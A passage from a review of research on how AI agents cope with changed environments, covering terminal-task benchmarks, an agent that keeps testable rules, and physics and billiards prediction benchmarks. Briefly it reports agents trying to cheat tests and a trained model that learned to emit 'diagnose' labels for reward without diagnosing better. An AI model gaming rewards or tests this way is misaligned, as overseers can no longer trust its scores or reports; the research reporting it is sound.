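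### A command that stops working

One task asks the agent to start MLflow, a server that tracks machine-learning models, then train a small model and register it there. Agents usually start the server with `nohup`, a command that keeps a program running after the terminal closes. On the altered machine, the system first finds a different script with the same name that will not start servers. The real `nohup` is still on the machine, and the server also starts normally without `nohup`. Only a few entries in the transition function have changed, but the usual plan depends on one of them.

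GPT-5.4-mini received the error "Operation not permitted" in two runs. In one, it read the log, identified `nohup` as the obstacle, started the server without it and passed all three tests. In the other, it kept trying commands that used `nohup` and failed all three. Since the model started the server without `nohup` in the successful run, the failure did not come from ignorance of other ways to start a server.

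Some changes produce no error. In a task about counting messages in log files, the altered machine stores the logs in a text encoding that puts a zero byte between letters, so the usual search finds nothing. In one run, GPT-5.5 found the zero counts suspicious but repeated the search and reported them anyway. In another run, the weaker GPT-5.4-mini inspected the raw bytes, decoded the files and reported the correct counts.

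### How the researchers built the tasks

Singh and colleagues' pipeline, AGNI (short for Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), uses GPT-5.5 in every role that needs a language model:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. The task stays in the pool only if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. GPT-5.5 reads these attempts and a reference solution, and lists the assumptions behind them.
3. It proposes changes that would break an assumption, then writes the altered environment and a new reference solution.
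4. The new solution must pass the tests in the altered environment, and the old one must fail.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the altered task eight times, and at least one attempt must succeed.
6. GPT-5.5 reviews those attempts. It rejects the task if any successful attempt did not adapt to the change, or if any attempt tried to cheat the tests.

The changes fall into four kinds.

| Kind | What changes | Example |
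|---|---|---|
| Perception | what the agent finds, and where | a similar-looking file sits next to the right one |
| Control | the tools and commands it can use | a common utility is missing |
| Constraints | what it is allowed or able to do | the working directory is read-only |
| Dynamics | how commands and programs behave | a language setting changes the order of sorted output |

The final test sets contain 345 pairs of original and altered tasks. Of these, 140 come from Endless Terminals (a large collection of generated tasks), 118 from TB-Lite (a benchmark suited to smaller models), and 87 from the harder Terminal-Bench 2.

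### The adaptation gap

Let P_original and P_altered be an agent's success rates on the two versions, and P_told its success rate on the altered version when the instructions also describe the change. Then

adaptation gap = P_original − P_altered

recovery fraction = (P_told − P_altered) / (P_original − P_altered)

If an agent solves 80 percent of the original tasks and 50 percent of the altered ones, but 71 percent of the altered ones when told about the change, its gap is 30 points and its recovery fraction is 0.7. The table gives success rates in percent on the original and altered tasks, from five attempts at each task.

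| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
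| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average gap | 30.7 points | 26.0 points | 16.5 points |

Every model did worse on the altered tasks in every test set. The gap in points understates the losses of weak models, because a model can't lose more points than it had. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 lost 14.3 points, which was two thirds of its original success rate, while GPT-5.4-mini lost 29.3 points, which was less than 40 percent of its original rate. Measured as a share of original success, the average losses on the three test sets were 37, 41 and 29 percent, a smaller difference between sets than the gap in points shows.

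Newer models have a similar weakness in a related test. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 67.35 percent of coding tasks in an unchanged workspace, but only 24.79 percent when the workspace or the requirements changed partway through.

### What the selection does to the numbers

The test sets include only changes that make the old solution fail. The gap therefore measures how agents cope once a change has broken the usual approach, not how often ordinary software changes would break it. Singh and colleagues report that 72 percent of the changes scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for plausibility, but GPT-5.5 both invented the changes and rated them.

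The requirement that GPT-5.5 solve each altered task probably favours that model, because it excludes tasks that only Kimi-2.6 could solve. The filter is loose, since a task that GPT-5.5 solves one time in ten has a 57 percent chance of passing. It mainly removes tasks that GPT-5.5 almost never solves, which are probably most common in Terminal-Bench 2, the hardest set. That is also the only set where GPT-5.5 has the smallest gap. On Endless Terminals, Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost fewer points than GPT-5.5.

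The design also works against GPT-5.5, because the broken assumptions came partly from its own attempts. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found signs that examples written to defeat one model are disproportionately hard for that model. Singh and colleagues checked for this by counting how often each model used the component they had changed. Every model used it in 90.7 to 99.0 percent of runs on each test set, and at most 2.7 percent of successful runs avoided it. The changes therefore affected the other models' usual approaches nearly as often as GPT-5.5's.

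The results for GPT-5.4-mini need more caution. Singh and colleagues use it as their main example of a strong model that adapts poorly. It beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 5 points on the original Endless Terminals tasks and lost to it by 12 on the altered ones. However, to cover a range of difficulty, the researchers sorted candidate pairs by how far the scores of GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller model, Ministral-14B, had dropped, and sampled from each group. If this gave extra weight to pairs on which GPT-5.4-mini had done badly, it enlarged that model's gap between the original and altered tasks. A second reversal, between GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20, doesn't have this problem.

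### Stale assumptions or weak reasoning

An altered task is harder than the original because the agent starts with a false belief about the machine, and because the task often takes extra work even for an agent that knows about the change. The gap in performance between the two versions therefore reflects both effects.

Telling models about the change helps separate failures caused by not knowing about it from failures to work around it, though only partly. Singh and colleagues added a short note to the instructions that described the change but did not suggest a way around it. On the Endless Terminals tasks, the models recovered 71.7 percent of the gap on average (range 59.2 to 82.1 percent). Most of the loss therefore came from not knowing what had changed, and the models could usually do the remaining work. The placement of the note may have helped, since *Experience Rot* (2026) found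 that agents use documentation attached to the task message much more than documentation in the system prompt or a tool's description. In *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the instructions always match the altered environment, and GPT-5.5 still solved only 62.8 percent of 441 original and modified Terminal-Bench tasks, though some of the modified versions also have stricter requirements.

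However, the note both alerts the agent to something unusual and gives it the diagnosis, which the agent would otherwise have to work out. To see which of the two the agents lacked, the researchers had GPT-5.5 label every step of the runs on altered Endless Terminals tasks. The table compares two models by the percentage of runs in which each event occurred.

| Event | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
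| Treated the evidence as unexpected | 80.6 | 80.0 |
| Identified what had changed | 78.5 | 55.3 |
| Found an approach that got past the obstacle | 77.5 | 47.1 |
| Repeated a failed approach at least once | 9.8 | 40.7 |

Grok detected that something was wrong as often as GPT-5.5 did, but often failed to identify the cause. Labelling may explain part of this difference, because the judge counted only diagnoses that were visible in the run, and Grok probably left less evidence of its reasoning because it ran without extended reasoning. But Grok also repeated failed approaches four times as often, which can be seen from the commands alone.

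Agents can also ignore evidence altogether. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer et al., 2026) placed complete solutions inside the environments of three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, agents came across the solution in 79 to 81 percent of runs but opened or used it in only 37 to 50 percent. In most runs where they came across the solution but did not open or use it, their reasoning never mentioned it. Agents used the solution far more often when it was in the prompt. Nothing in these environments was broken, so agents could continue with their usual plans. A failed command is harder to overlook, which may explain why recognition was so common in Singh and colleagues' runs.

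More reasoning helps some models. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success on altered tasks from 41.5 to 61.9 percent and cut its gap from 44.0 to 32.6 points. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 74.2 percent of the altered tasks with extended reasoning turned off, more than GPT-5.4-mini did at high effort. The amount of reasoning therefore explains little of the difference between models.

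General ability still matters, since the four models that did best on the original tasks also did best on the altered ones in all three sets. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) found a similar correlation when it changed the default conditions of familiar tasks, and concluded that models combine memorised procedures with reasoning that transfers. Singh and colleagues' results fit that description. The models know enough to recover from most of these changes, but many do not reliably correct their beliefs about the machine after an unexpected result.

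### Training on altered environments

Singh and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning. One method rewarded only success on 8,000 ordinary tasks. Another, from Shrivastava and colleagues, also trained the model to predict the terminal's output. A third used 4,000 of the ordinary tasks and an altered version of each. The table gives success rates in percent on held-out tasks from Endless Terminals.

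| Training | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 7.1 | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks | 56.9 | 11.1 | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks, with output prediction | 68.7 | 26.3 | 38% |
| Original and altered tasks | 59.8 | 29.5 | 49% |
| Original and altered tasks, with labelled actions | 64.3 | 37.9 | 59% |

The researchers concluded that neither method using only ordinary tasks narrowed the gap. This is correct in points, since the gap grew from 29.2 to 45.8 with ordinary training and to 42.4 with output prediction. But output prediction nearly doubled the share of success that the model kept. Learning to predict ordinary terminal output therefore seems to help when a terminal behaves unusually, perhaps because the model also learns to predict error messages and failed commands.

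Altered tasks helped more, without lowering success on the original tasks. In the last row, the model also labelled each command with its purpose, such as "inspect", "diagnose" or "revise". Rewarding these labels directly worked less well. One scheme rewarded new fixes after a failure if the model had first labelled a step "diagnose" or "revise". The model learned to use the labels without getting better at diagnosis. The share of failures followed by such a label within two commands rose from 31.5 to 88.2 percent, but success on altered tasks fell from 37.9 to 25.1 percent.

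GPT-5.5 created the changes for both training and testing, so the model may have learned to expect the kinds of obstacles GPT-5.5 tends to produce. The benefit was small in absolute terms on TB-Lite, a different source of tasks, where success on altered tasks rose from 2.7 percent after ordinary training to 5.0 percent.

Other training results support the use of varied environments. In *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026), agents trained with ambiguous requests and faulty tool replies improved on standard benchmarks too. Supervised fine-tuning has worked less well. Engländer and colleagues tried three forms of it, including training on recordings in which files disappeared and came back, and none made agents more likely to use the solutions they found. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) proposes a more direct form, which inserts an unexpected reply into a successful recording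 and trains the model to write the action that corrects for it.

Some of the gain from altered tasks may come from harder practice. In *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly modified tasks to make them longer or to require unusual settings and rarer skills, without aiming to break any particular assumption. Training on these tasks raised the scores of two Qwen models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 14.4 and 18.0 points. Singh and colleagues did not train a comparison model on equally hard but unaltered tasks, so their results don't show how much of their gain depends on the broken assumptions.

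## Rules that change without warning

Singh and colleagues altered each machine before the agent started. The problem is harder when a rule the agent has learned correctly later stops being true, because the agent's own experience then supports the wrong prediction.

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) measured how well eight language models cope when rules change without warning. In each episode, the agent handles batches of cases in a field such as finance or cybersecurity. Each case is a list of numbers, and the agent responds with one of four actions, from mild to strong. A hidden rule determines which numbers matter and whether each one calls for a stronger or weaker response. The agent can test cases of its own between batches, and it sees how much its choices earned. Partway through, without notice, one of the numbers stops mattering, a new one takes its place, and another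 starts to count in the opposite direction.

On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3 and GPT-6 Sol 61.9. The six models that did clearly better than chance lost an average of 26.9 points immediately after the rule changed, and by the end they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level. The agents were also asked to describe the rule before the change and again at the end, and the two descriptions were identical in 36.3 percent of eligible episodes. Requiring the agents to run more tests did not help, probably because they chose uninformative ones.

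### A store of testable rules

*EvoBelief*, from October 2026, keeps the knowledge that can go out of date in a separate place. A language model with frozen weights supplies general expectations. A store outside the model, empty at first, holds what the agent has learned about this particular environment. Each entry has the form

C and A ⇒ Y

where C is a condition, A an action and Y the observable result. The entry also records which objects the rule covers, how to test it and the outcome of every test. The frozen model is an implicit world model, and the store is an explicit one that corrects it.

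Before each action, the language model predicts the result. Ordinary code forms a hypothesis when the observation contradicts the prediction, or when the agent lacks a fact that would change its next action. A surprise can have several explanations, so the store may hold rival hypotheses. For example, if a compound breaks down when heated, the cause could be the temperature, the heating time or the vessel.

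Some tests happen by accident as the agent works on its task. Others are deliberate experiments. These use up the agent's limited actions, so it runs one only if the result could change what it does next. The code specifies in advance which outcomes would support the hypothesis and which would count against it, and treats unclear outcomes as neither.

A hypothesis cannot affect decisions until it meets the commitment condition:

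(episodes ≥ τ₁) and (bindings ≥ τ₂) and (independent tests ≥ τ₃)

In the household and grid tasks, a hypothesized rule needs supporting results from tests on at least two objects, called bindings, in at least two episodes. At least one of these results must be independent of any decision the hypothesis influenced.

The rule for cooling objects in ALFWorld shows how the count works. In task 74, the agent cooled bread while holding it at the open fridge. That made one episode and one object, so the rule was not yet active. In task 76, the same procedure cooled a lettuce, which brought both counts to two and activated the rule. In task 79, the agent was holding a mug at a countertop. The frozen model alone predicted that it could cool the mug from there, received the reply "Nothing happens", and never finished the task. With the rule, the agent walked to the fridge first and finished in ten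 decisions.

The part of the system that proposes actions never reads the rules. Code checks whether a rule's condition holds and, if it does, corrects the predicted result. The code can also chain several rules into a short plan and carry out the first step in place of the model's choice.

When a rule fails, the code first narrows it. If the cooling rule failed on a pan, for instance, the code would limit the rule to the kinds of object on which it had worked, then check the commitment condition again using the remaining evidence. A rule that no longer meets the condition stops affecting decisions, but the code keeps its record so that later successes can restore it. The code permanently retires a rule when repeated failures leave it with no supporting evidence.

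### The key that stops working

The main test of this process uses MiniGrid, a simple grid world. The agent has 24 steps to get through a locked door and lift a box in the next room. Of the three keys, the red one matches the door but never opens it. The blue key works in episodes 1 to 20 and the green key in episodes 21 to 40, and nobody tells the agent about the switch.

The researchers compared three systems built on Claude Haiku 4.5. One used only the frozen model's predictions. Another, WorldEvolver from *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, stores past transitions and written rules. The table shows the percentage of episodes each system solved before and after the switch. Each figure is based on 60 episodes.

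| Hidden condition, besides the key | Frozen model | WorldEvolver | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3 → 50.0 | 20.0 → 26.7 | 83.3 → 78.3 |
| The box lifts only if the door is shut and the agent's hands are empty | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 61.7 → 95.0 |
| The key only unlocks the door, and a second, empty-handed try opens it | 1.7 → 0 | 6.7 → 16.7 | 78.3 → 81.7 |

The frozen model's failures in the last two rows began long before the switch. In the first episode of one run, a plain agent with the same language model tried the red key three times, then the others, and opened the door with the blue key on its fourteenth step. It then failed three times to lift the box because the door was still open, and it never tried shutting the door. Adding predictions from the frozen model doesn't help, because they come from the same general knowledge that led the agent to the red key. Nothing carries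 over to the next episode, so the agent starts again with the same wrong expectations.

The switch did not hurt the frozen model in the first row because that model had never learned to rely on the blue key. The comparison therefore mainly measures the value of learning the hidden rules at all. Measuring the value of revising them would require a version of EvoBelief that learns rules but never retires them, and the published ablations do not include one.

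In one logged run, the agent replaced a rule that had stopped working. It confirmed in episode 6 that the blue key opened the locked door, and used this rule in every plan through episode 20. The rule failed in episodes 21 and 22. After these failures in two separate episodes, the code set aside the evidence from before the change, and the agent went back to experiments and the language model's suggestions. It succeeded again in episode 24 and confirmed a rule for the green key in episode 26. In all, the agent went three episodes without success and about five without a valid rule for the door.

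In the version where the door must be shut, EvoBelief did better after the switch than before. The first 20 episodes included the time it spent learning, and the switch changed only the key, so its rules about shutting the door and emptying its hands still held.

The gains carried over to random layouts not used during development, where EvoBelief solved 69.6 percent of episodes and the frozen model solved 1.3 percent. With the names of the colours and rooms also shuffled, EvoBelief solved 80.8 percent, so its rules did not depend on what a word like "blue" usually means.

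Much of EvoBelief's success comes from its experiments. Without them, its success rate fell from 79.2 to 0.4 percent. In another test, the agent ran experiments and learned rules but carried out no plans based on those rules. It still solved 57.1 percent of episodes, compared with 69.6 percent for the full system. An experiment can take the agent most of the way to the box. In one episode, 12 of the agent's 14 decisions were steps in experiments, and it then finished the task by following the language model's own suggestion.

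### What earlier systems do with an outdated rule

Earlier agents also wrote rules from experience, but they were mostly designed for fixed environments. In *WALL-E* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a language model proposed rules from recorded play and turned them into code, which then overrode the model's own predictions of whether an action would succeed. After each round, the model edited or discarded rules that contradicted the new recordings. A program then kept a small set of rules that corrected as many prediction errors as possible. The set stopped changing after about four rounds.

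WALL-E could probably not have learned the rule change in MiniGrid. Its instructions allow only rules that describe when an action will fail and don't name a particular item, which excludes "the blue key opens the door". One of its Minecraft rules is that mining fails if the tool is unsuitable for the material. The code can ask a language model whether a tool is suitable, but for the MiniGrid door a language model would probably choose the red key.

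*WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested a later version of the WALL-E agent in survival games with altered rules, including one where cows shoot arrows. The rules contradicted general knowledge but did not change during play. The agent earned an average reward of 6.7, compared with 3.6 without learned rules. Without the step that removes poor rules, the reward fell to 1.5, lower than with no learned rules at all. That step ranks rules by the past errors they correct and ignores new errors they cause, so a rule that corrected many errors before a change could be kept after it stopped being true.

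WorldEvolver phases out outdated rules gradually. Each rule starts with a score of 1. A success adds 1/n and a failure subtracts 1/n, where n is the number of rules in the store, and the language model sees only rules with a score above 0. In a store of ten rules, the model stops seeing a new rule after ten failures. If the rule had succeeded 20 times before the change, its score would be 3, and the model would stop seeing it only after 30 failures. EvoBelief set aside its old evidence after two failures.

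WorldEvolver never deletes past transitions and retrieves those whose actions are worded most like the action under consideration, so old records of the blue key opening the door could keep appearing beside newer ones. The MiniGrid results don't show how much this matters, because WorldEvolver solved so few episodes before the switch. When a program must reproduce the whole history, as in Schema, no single rule about the key fits the transitions before and after the switch unless it includes the time of the switch.

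### When the rules stay the same

ALFWorld's rules never change, so it shows how much the store helps when the agent has nothing to revise. The table gives the percentage of 134 new tasks that each system completed with GPT-5.4. In the last column, every agent could also look up records of its earlier episodes.

| System | Without records | With records |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 46.3 | 50.0 |
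| ITP-I | 39.6 | 40.3 |
| Frozen model | 44.8 | 55.2 |
| WorldEvolver | 61.9 | 72.4 |
| EvoBelief | 76.1 | 76.9 |

Without records, EvoBelief needed only eight rules, covering actions such as taking, opening and heating. About 86 percent of the decisions it based on these rules were in a different type of task from the one where it had confirmed the rule. When every agent had records, EvoBelief's lead over WorldEvolver shrank to 4.5 points, which could be due to chance. So in a stable environment, an agent with good records gains little from testing its rules.

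ITP-I, the version of *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) that needs no training, has the agent decide how many steps to look ahead, imagine them, and then act. *Imagine-then-Plan* reports that this improves success. But ITP-I scored below the plain agent in all eight household and science-game comparisons in *EvoBelief*, and in seven of eight in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*. The second paper also found that ITP-I predicted single steps worse than the same model did when simply asked, because ITP-I added invented details. Both papers tested ITP-I as a competitor to their own systems, but their agreement makes a real weakness likely.

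### Finding a formula

In DiscoveryWorld, a simulated world for scientific tasks, the agent sometimes has to find a numerical law. In the Reactor Lab tasks, reactors start only when tuned to within 2 Hz of the right frequency. That frequency depends on a property of the crystal inside, and both the property and the formula linking it to the frequency vary from task to task.

The agent measures crystals, fits several possible formulas and uses experiments to eliminate them. It must then predict the frequency for a crystal it has not tried, and the formula is accepted only if the reactor starts there. In one of the harder tasks, the agent eliminated 17 rivals and arrived at

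frequency = 14.00 t² + 32.99 t + 568.99

where t is the crystal's temperature. For a crystal with t = 11.5, this gives 2,800 Hz, and the reactor started at 2,800 Hz.

With GPT-5.4, EvoBelief completed 10 of 12 normal tasks and 7 of 12 harder ones, running an average of four experiments per task. The plain agent, WorldEvolver and the benchmark's own hypothesis-testing agent completed none. EvoBelief also completed none of ten tasks when it was given a formula from other tasks but could not run local experiments. It could name the right property but never the right coefficients.

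### How much the design supplies

EvoBelief relies heavily on code that people wrote for each environment. This code turns every step into a typed transition, a structured record of which objects changed and how. In ALFWorld and MiniGrid, code also derives the rules from these records, so the language model never has to decide what kinds of things the rules can cover. In MiniGrid there are only a few, such as the key in hand and the state of the door. But when a command fails on a real computer, thousands of facts about the machine could be responsible, and nobody has written a comparable record format that covers them.

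Requiring several confirmations before a rule takes effect protects against coincidences but delays new rules after a change. This protection added little in MiniGrid, where the success rate was 69.6 percent for the full system and 68.3 percent when rules took effect after their first success. Every action in MiniGrid has a fixed result, so one clear success is nearly as informative as two.

Random effects make rules harder to confirm and to retire. In the room with three keys, the red key opens the stiff lock nine times in ten. If the agent uses it once in each of 20 episodes, the probability of at least two failures is about 61 percent. Under the MiniGrid procedure, two failures in different episodes are enough to set aside the old evidence, so the agent would often abandon a rule that was still true. The researchers acknowledge that random effects call for statistical tests instead of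 fixed counts. Five Reactor Lab tasks hid the crucial property in a radiation reading with random background noise, and EvoBelief failed all five.

Partial observation can also make a true rule look false. In another set of DiscoveryWorld tasks, the agent had to find out which soil nutrients a seed needs. An early version of EvoBelief retired a correct rule because nothing grew in a patch of suitable soil, but the agent couldn't see whether the patch contained a seed. That version completed none of its six tasks. The researchers changed the code so that an absence of plants counts against a rule only after the agent has planted a seed and waited long enough. The revised version completed 19 of 24 new tasks.

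Outside simulations, some experiments can't be undone, and the researchers suggest risk limits or human approval for them. An agent that couldn't run these experiments would have to wait until it noticed a rule change during its ordinary work. In MiniGrid, the version without experiments solved almost nothing.

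## Predicting how objects move

In MiniGrid, a key either opens the door or it doesn't, but a rolling ball can have any position, speed or spin, and a tiny difference can decide whether it hits another ball. Yann LeCun, who developed the convolutional neural network in the late 1980s, argues that a model can't learn processes like this from text alone. He has a commercial interest in the question, because he left Meta and raised a reported $1 billion for AMI, a company that builds world models of physical environments, according to Dina (2026) in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

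### LeCun's argument and the replies

At the computer vision conference ECCV in September 2026, LeCun gave the example of a camera pointed at the corner of a room, where the next frame depends on whether someone is about to walk in and nothing in the current frame reveals that. A model that has to predict every pixel therefore puts effort into details that nobody could predict. He prefers models that predict an abstract summary without those details, like the joint-embedding models in the next section. In the same talk, which appears in Chinese in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, he noted that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, while no car can drive itself everywhere despite billions of hours of recordings.

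In October, LeCun accepted that next-word prediction works well for code and mathematics, but said that most information about the real world is much harder to predict than language (IT之家, *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). In the latest version of his argument, he compares the amount of data in text with the amount a child receives through sight (杨, *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, 2026). He puts nearly all public text at 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or roughly 100 terabytes. A four-year-old who has been awake for about 16,000 hours has received roughly the same amount through the optic nerves, which carry about 2 megabytes per second.

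This comparison counts bytes rather than information. A child sees nearly the same image from one moment to the next, while a physics textbook condenses centuries of measurements into a few hundred pages. Many current language models also train on images, so an argument about text alone doesn't fully apply to them.

Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, defend a milder version of LeCun's view. They accept that language models represent the states of objects and some physical regularities, but point out that next-word training does not force these representations to be causally consistent. The orbit experiments support this, since a network predicted planets' positions accurately without learning the force law. In their own experiment, Alaswad and colleagues took the rules of a game, which existed only in ordinary language, and turned them into a simulator.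 Agents trained in the simulator won about 79 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for language models that played from the text. So the text contained the transition function, but the models used it much better as a program.

LeCun's concession about code suggests the same reply. A physics simulator is a program, so a model that is good at code might not need to predict motion itself if it can write or run a simulator.

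### Solving physics problems

Frontier models are good at solving physics problems. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to audit 308 apparent model errors on six sets of problems. The question or its reference answer was flawed in 194 cases, the grader had rejected a correct answer in 95, and the model was wrong in only 19. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is equal.

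The table shows average accuracy in percent before and after the researchers corrected the grading and repaired or removed flawed questions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 date from mid-2026, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from early 2026.

| Problem set | Questions kept | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 87 of 100 | 26.5 → 90.2 | 39.5 → 87.6 | 46.5 → 89.9 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 of 100 | 13.0 → 94.6 | 7.5 → 84.8 | 11.3 → 87.8 |
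| UGPhysics | 82 of 100 | 83.0 → 92.1 | 78.3 → 87.8 | 86.5 → 90.9 |
| HLE-Physics | 116 of 202 | 47.3 → 78.7 | 47.0 → 75.7 | 41.0 → 64.9 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 49 of 50 | 61.0 → 87.2 | 53.5 → 85.2 | 50.5 → 78.1 |
| CritPt | 54 of 70 | 32.3 → 87.5 | 28.6 → 78.2 | 17.7 → 54.6 |

The corrected scores are probably a little too high for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the first four sets, the physicists checked only questions that it had failed on every attempt, so they removed flawed questions that had lowered its score and kept any flawed ones it had passed. On the last three sets, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 could use tools. Even so, the old scores clearly understated the models' knowledge.

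Many of the remaining errors came from applying correct physical rules where they don't hold. In a problem about a projectile that explodes in flight, GPT-5.6 Sol applied a rule about the centre of mass to the fragments' landing points. The rule applies to the fragments' positions at a single moment, but they can land at different times. Ansari and colleagues also tried GPT-based agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents fully solved none of them.

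Exam-style problems don't show how much a model relies on having seen the same laws in training. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) describes invented worlds in everyday language and asks three models from the first half of 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to work out the laws and make predictions. In a world where force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration, 6 of 15 attempts passed. In a more complicated world, none did. There, the models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often got its size wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics.

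### One collision, three kinds of answer

Suppose a white billiard ball moves at 1 metre per second into a red one at rest. Both are 57 millimetres wide, and there is no spin, friction or loss of energy. When they touch, the line joining their centres is at 30 degrees to the white ball's path.

An answer in words might be that the red ball moves off to one side and the white ball to the other, with the red one faster. This is correct, and it is enough for a player to choose between hitting the red ball and missing it, but not to predict whether the red ball will drop into a pocket.

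A formula gives the speeds and directions. If v is the white ball's speed and θ is the angle between its path and the line of centres, then

red ball's speed = v cos θ, along the line of centres

white ball's speed = v sin θ, at right angles to that line

With θ = 30 degrees, the red ball leaves at 0.87 metres per second and the white ball at 0.50. The formula is exact for this collision, but it has to be applied again with a new angle each time a ball hits something else.

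A numerical simulation does this automatically by moving the balls forward in small time steps, checking for contact, applying the formula when two balls touch, and recording every position. It also adds its own errors. With steps of 0.005 seconds, the white ball moves 5 millimetres between checks, so a simple program may detect the contact up to 5 millimetres late and calculate θ as up to 32.7 degrees instead of 30. Steps a tenth as long reduce the largest error to about 0.3 degrees, and a more precise program solves for the exact moment of contact.

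None of these methods can correct an error in the starting state, and collisions magnify such errors. Place three red balls in a straight line ahead of the white one, with 57 centimetres, or ten ball widths, from each centre to the next. A perfect shot sends each ball straight into the one behind it. If a ball's direction is off by an angle e, then the ball it hits leaves with an error of

arcsin(10 sin e) − e

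which is about nine times e when e is small. The table shows how far off course each red ball goes.

| Error in the shot | First red ball | Second red ball | Third red ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 9.1° | not hit | not hit |
| 0.1° | 0.9° | 8.1° | not hit |
| 0.01° | 0.09° | 0.8° | 7.3° |

Aiming a shot ten times more precisely extends an accurate prediction by only one collision. A model that predicts the shot from a picture can therefore fail in perception, by misreading the picture, or in state prediction, by working out the consequences wrongly. If it has a simulator, it can also fail by using the simulator badly.

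### Billiards from a single picture

*BilliardPhys-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) tests perception and state prediction together. Models receive a picture of a table with seven numbered balls. An arrow shows the direction of the white ball, and its speed appears in the corner. The prompt gives the rules, including elastic collisions and the amount of friction. Models must predict which balls and walls the white ball will hit, and where every ball will be after a set time between 1 and 5 seconds. The balls are usually still moving at that point, because friction is so low that a ball rolling at 1 metre per second would take about 50 seconds to stop.

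A predicted position counts as correct if it is within one ball radius of the true one. The models tested date from autumn 2025 to spring 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the tested models, with 200 scenes for each time.

| Model | Balls hit | Walls hit | Positions after 1 s | Positions after 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.4 | 90.3 | 86.9 | above 60 |
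| Qwen3.6-Plus | 47.7 | 87.4 | 57.0 | 44.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.0 | 22.6 | 77.9 | 62.3 |

GPT-5.5 had the best overall score, 73.58 percent, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro with 72.29 percent. Both used about eight times as many tokens as the other models, mostly for reasoning. More reasoning helped a great deal with collisions. GPT-5.4 Pro, which reasons for longer than the standard GPT-5.4, named the right balls 78.0 percent of the time, compared with 15.7 percent for the standard version.

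Wang and colleagues call the most common error "stasis bias", a tendency to predict that nothing will happen when the outcome is hard to work out. They also report that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 placed the balls well but were poor at naming the ones that would collide, and treat these as separate abilities. But most balls never move. If half the scenes have no collision and the other half have one struck ball, a model that gets the white ball wrong and leaves every other ball where it started would get about 79 percent of positions right. GPT-5.4 scored 80.9 after 1 second and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 77.9, so their results may mostly reflect reading the starting positions from the picture.

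The collision scores are also hard to interpret. A model that always answered "no" would be right about most balls, so 15.7 percent is too low to come from the ball-by-ball scoring that Wang and colleagues describe. The score may count only the collisions that actually occur.

The benchmark can't distinguish errors in reading the image from errors in predicting the motion, because the models never received the starting positions as numbers. If the arrow is 100 pixels long, a one-pixel sideways error at its tip changes the direction by 0.57 degrees, enough to make the prediction wrong after one or two collisions. Giving the same models the coordinates as text would show how much of the error comes from misreading the image.

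Models have had trouble seeing motion. In *Beyond Static Vision*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed models five frames of a video of a moving fluid and asked them to pick the next one from four options. GPT-4o, from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, chose correctly 31 to 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Making models larger helped little, and letting them reason first helped somewhat more. These models are now old, and the test involves no calculation, so it doesn't show whether a model could predict a fluid's motion from numbers.

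### Measuring with a simulator

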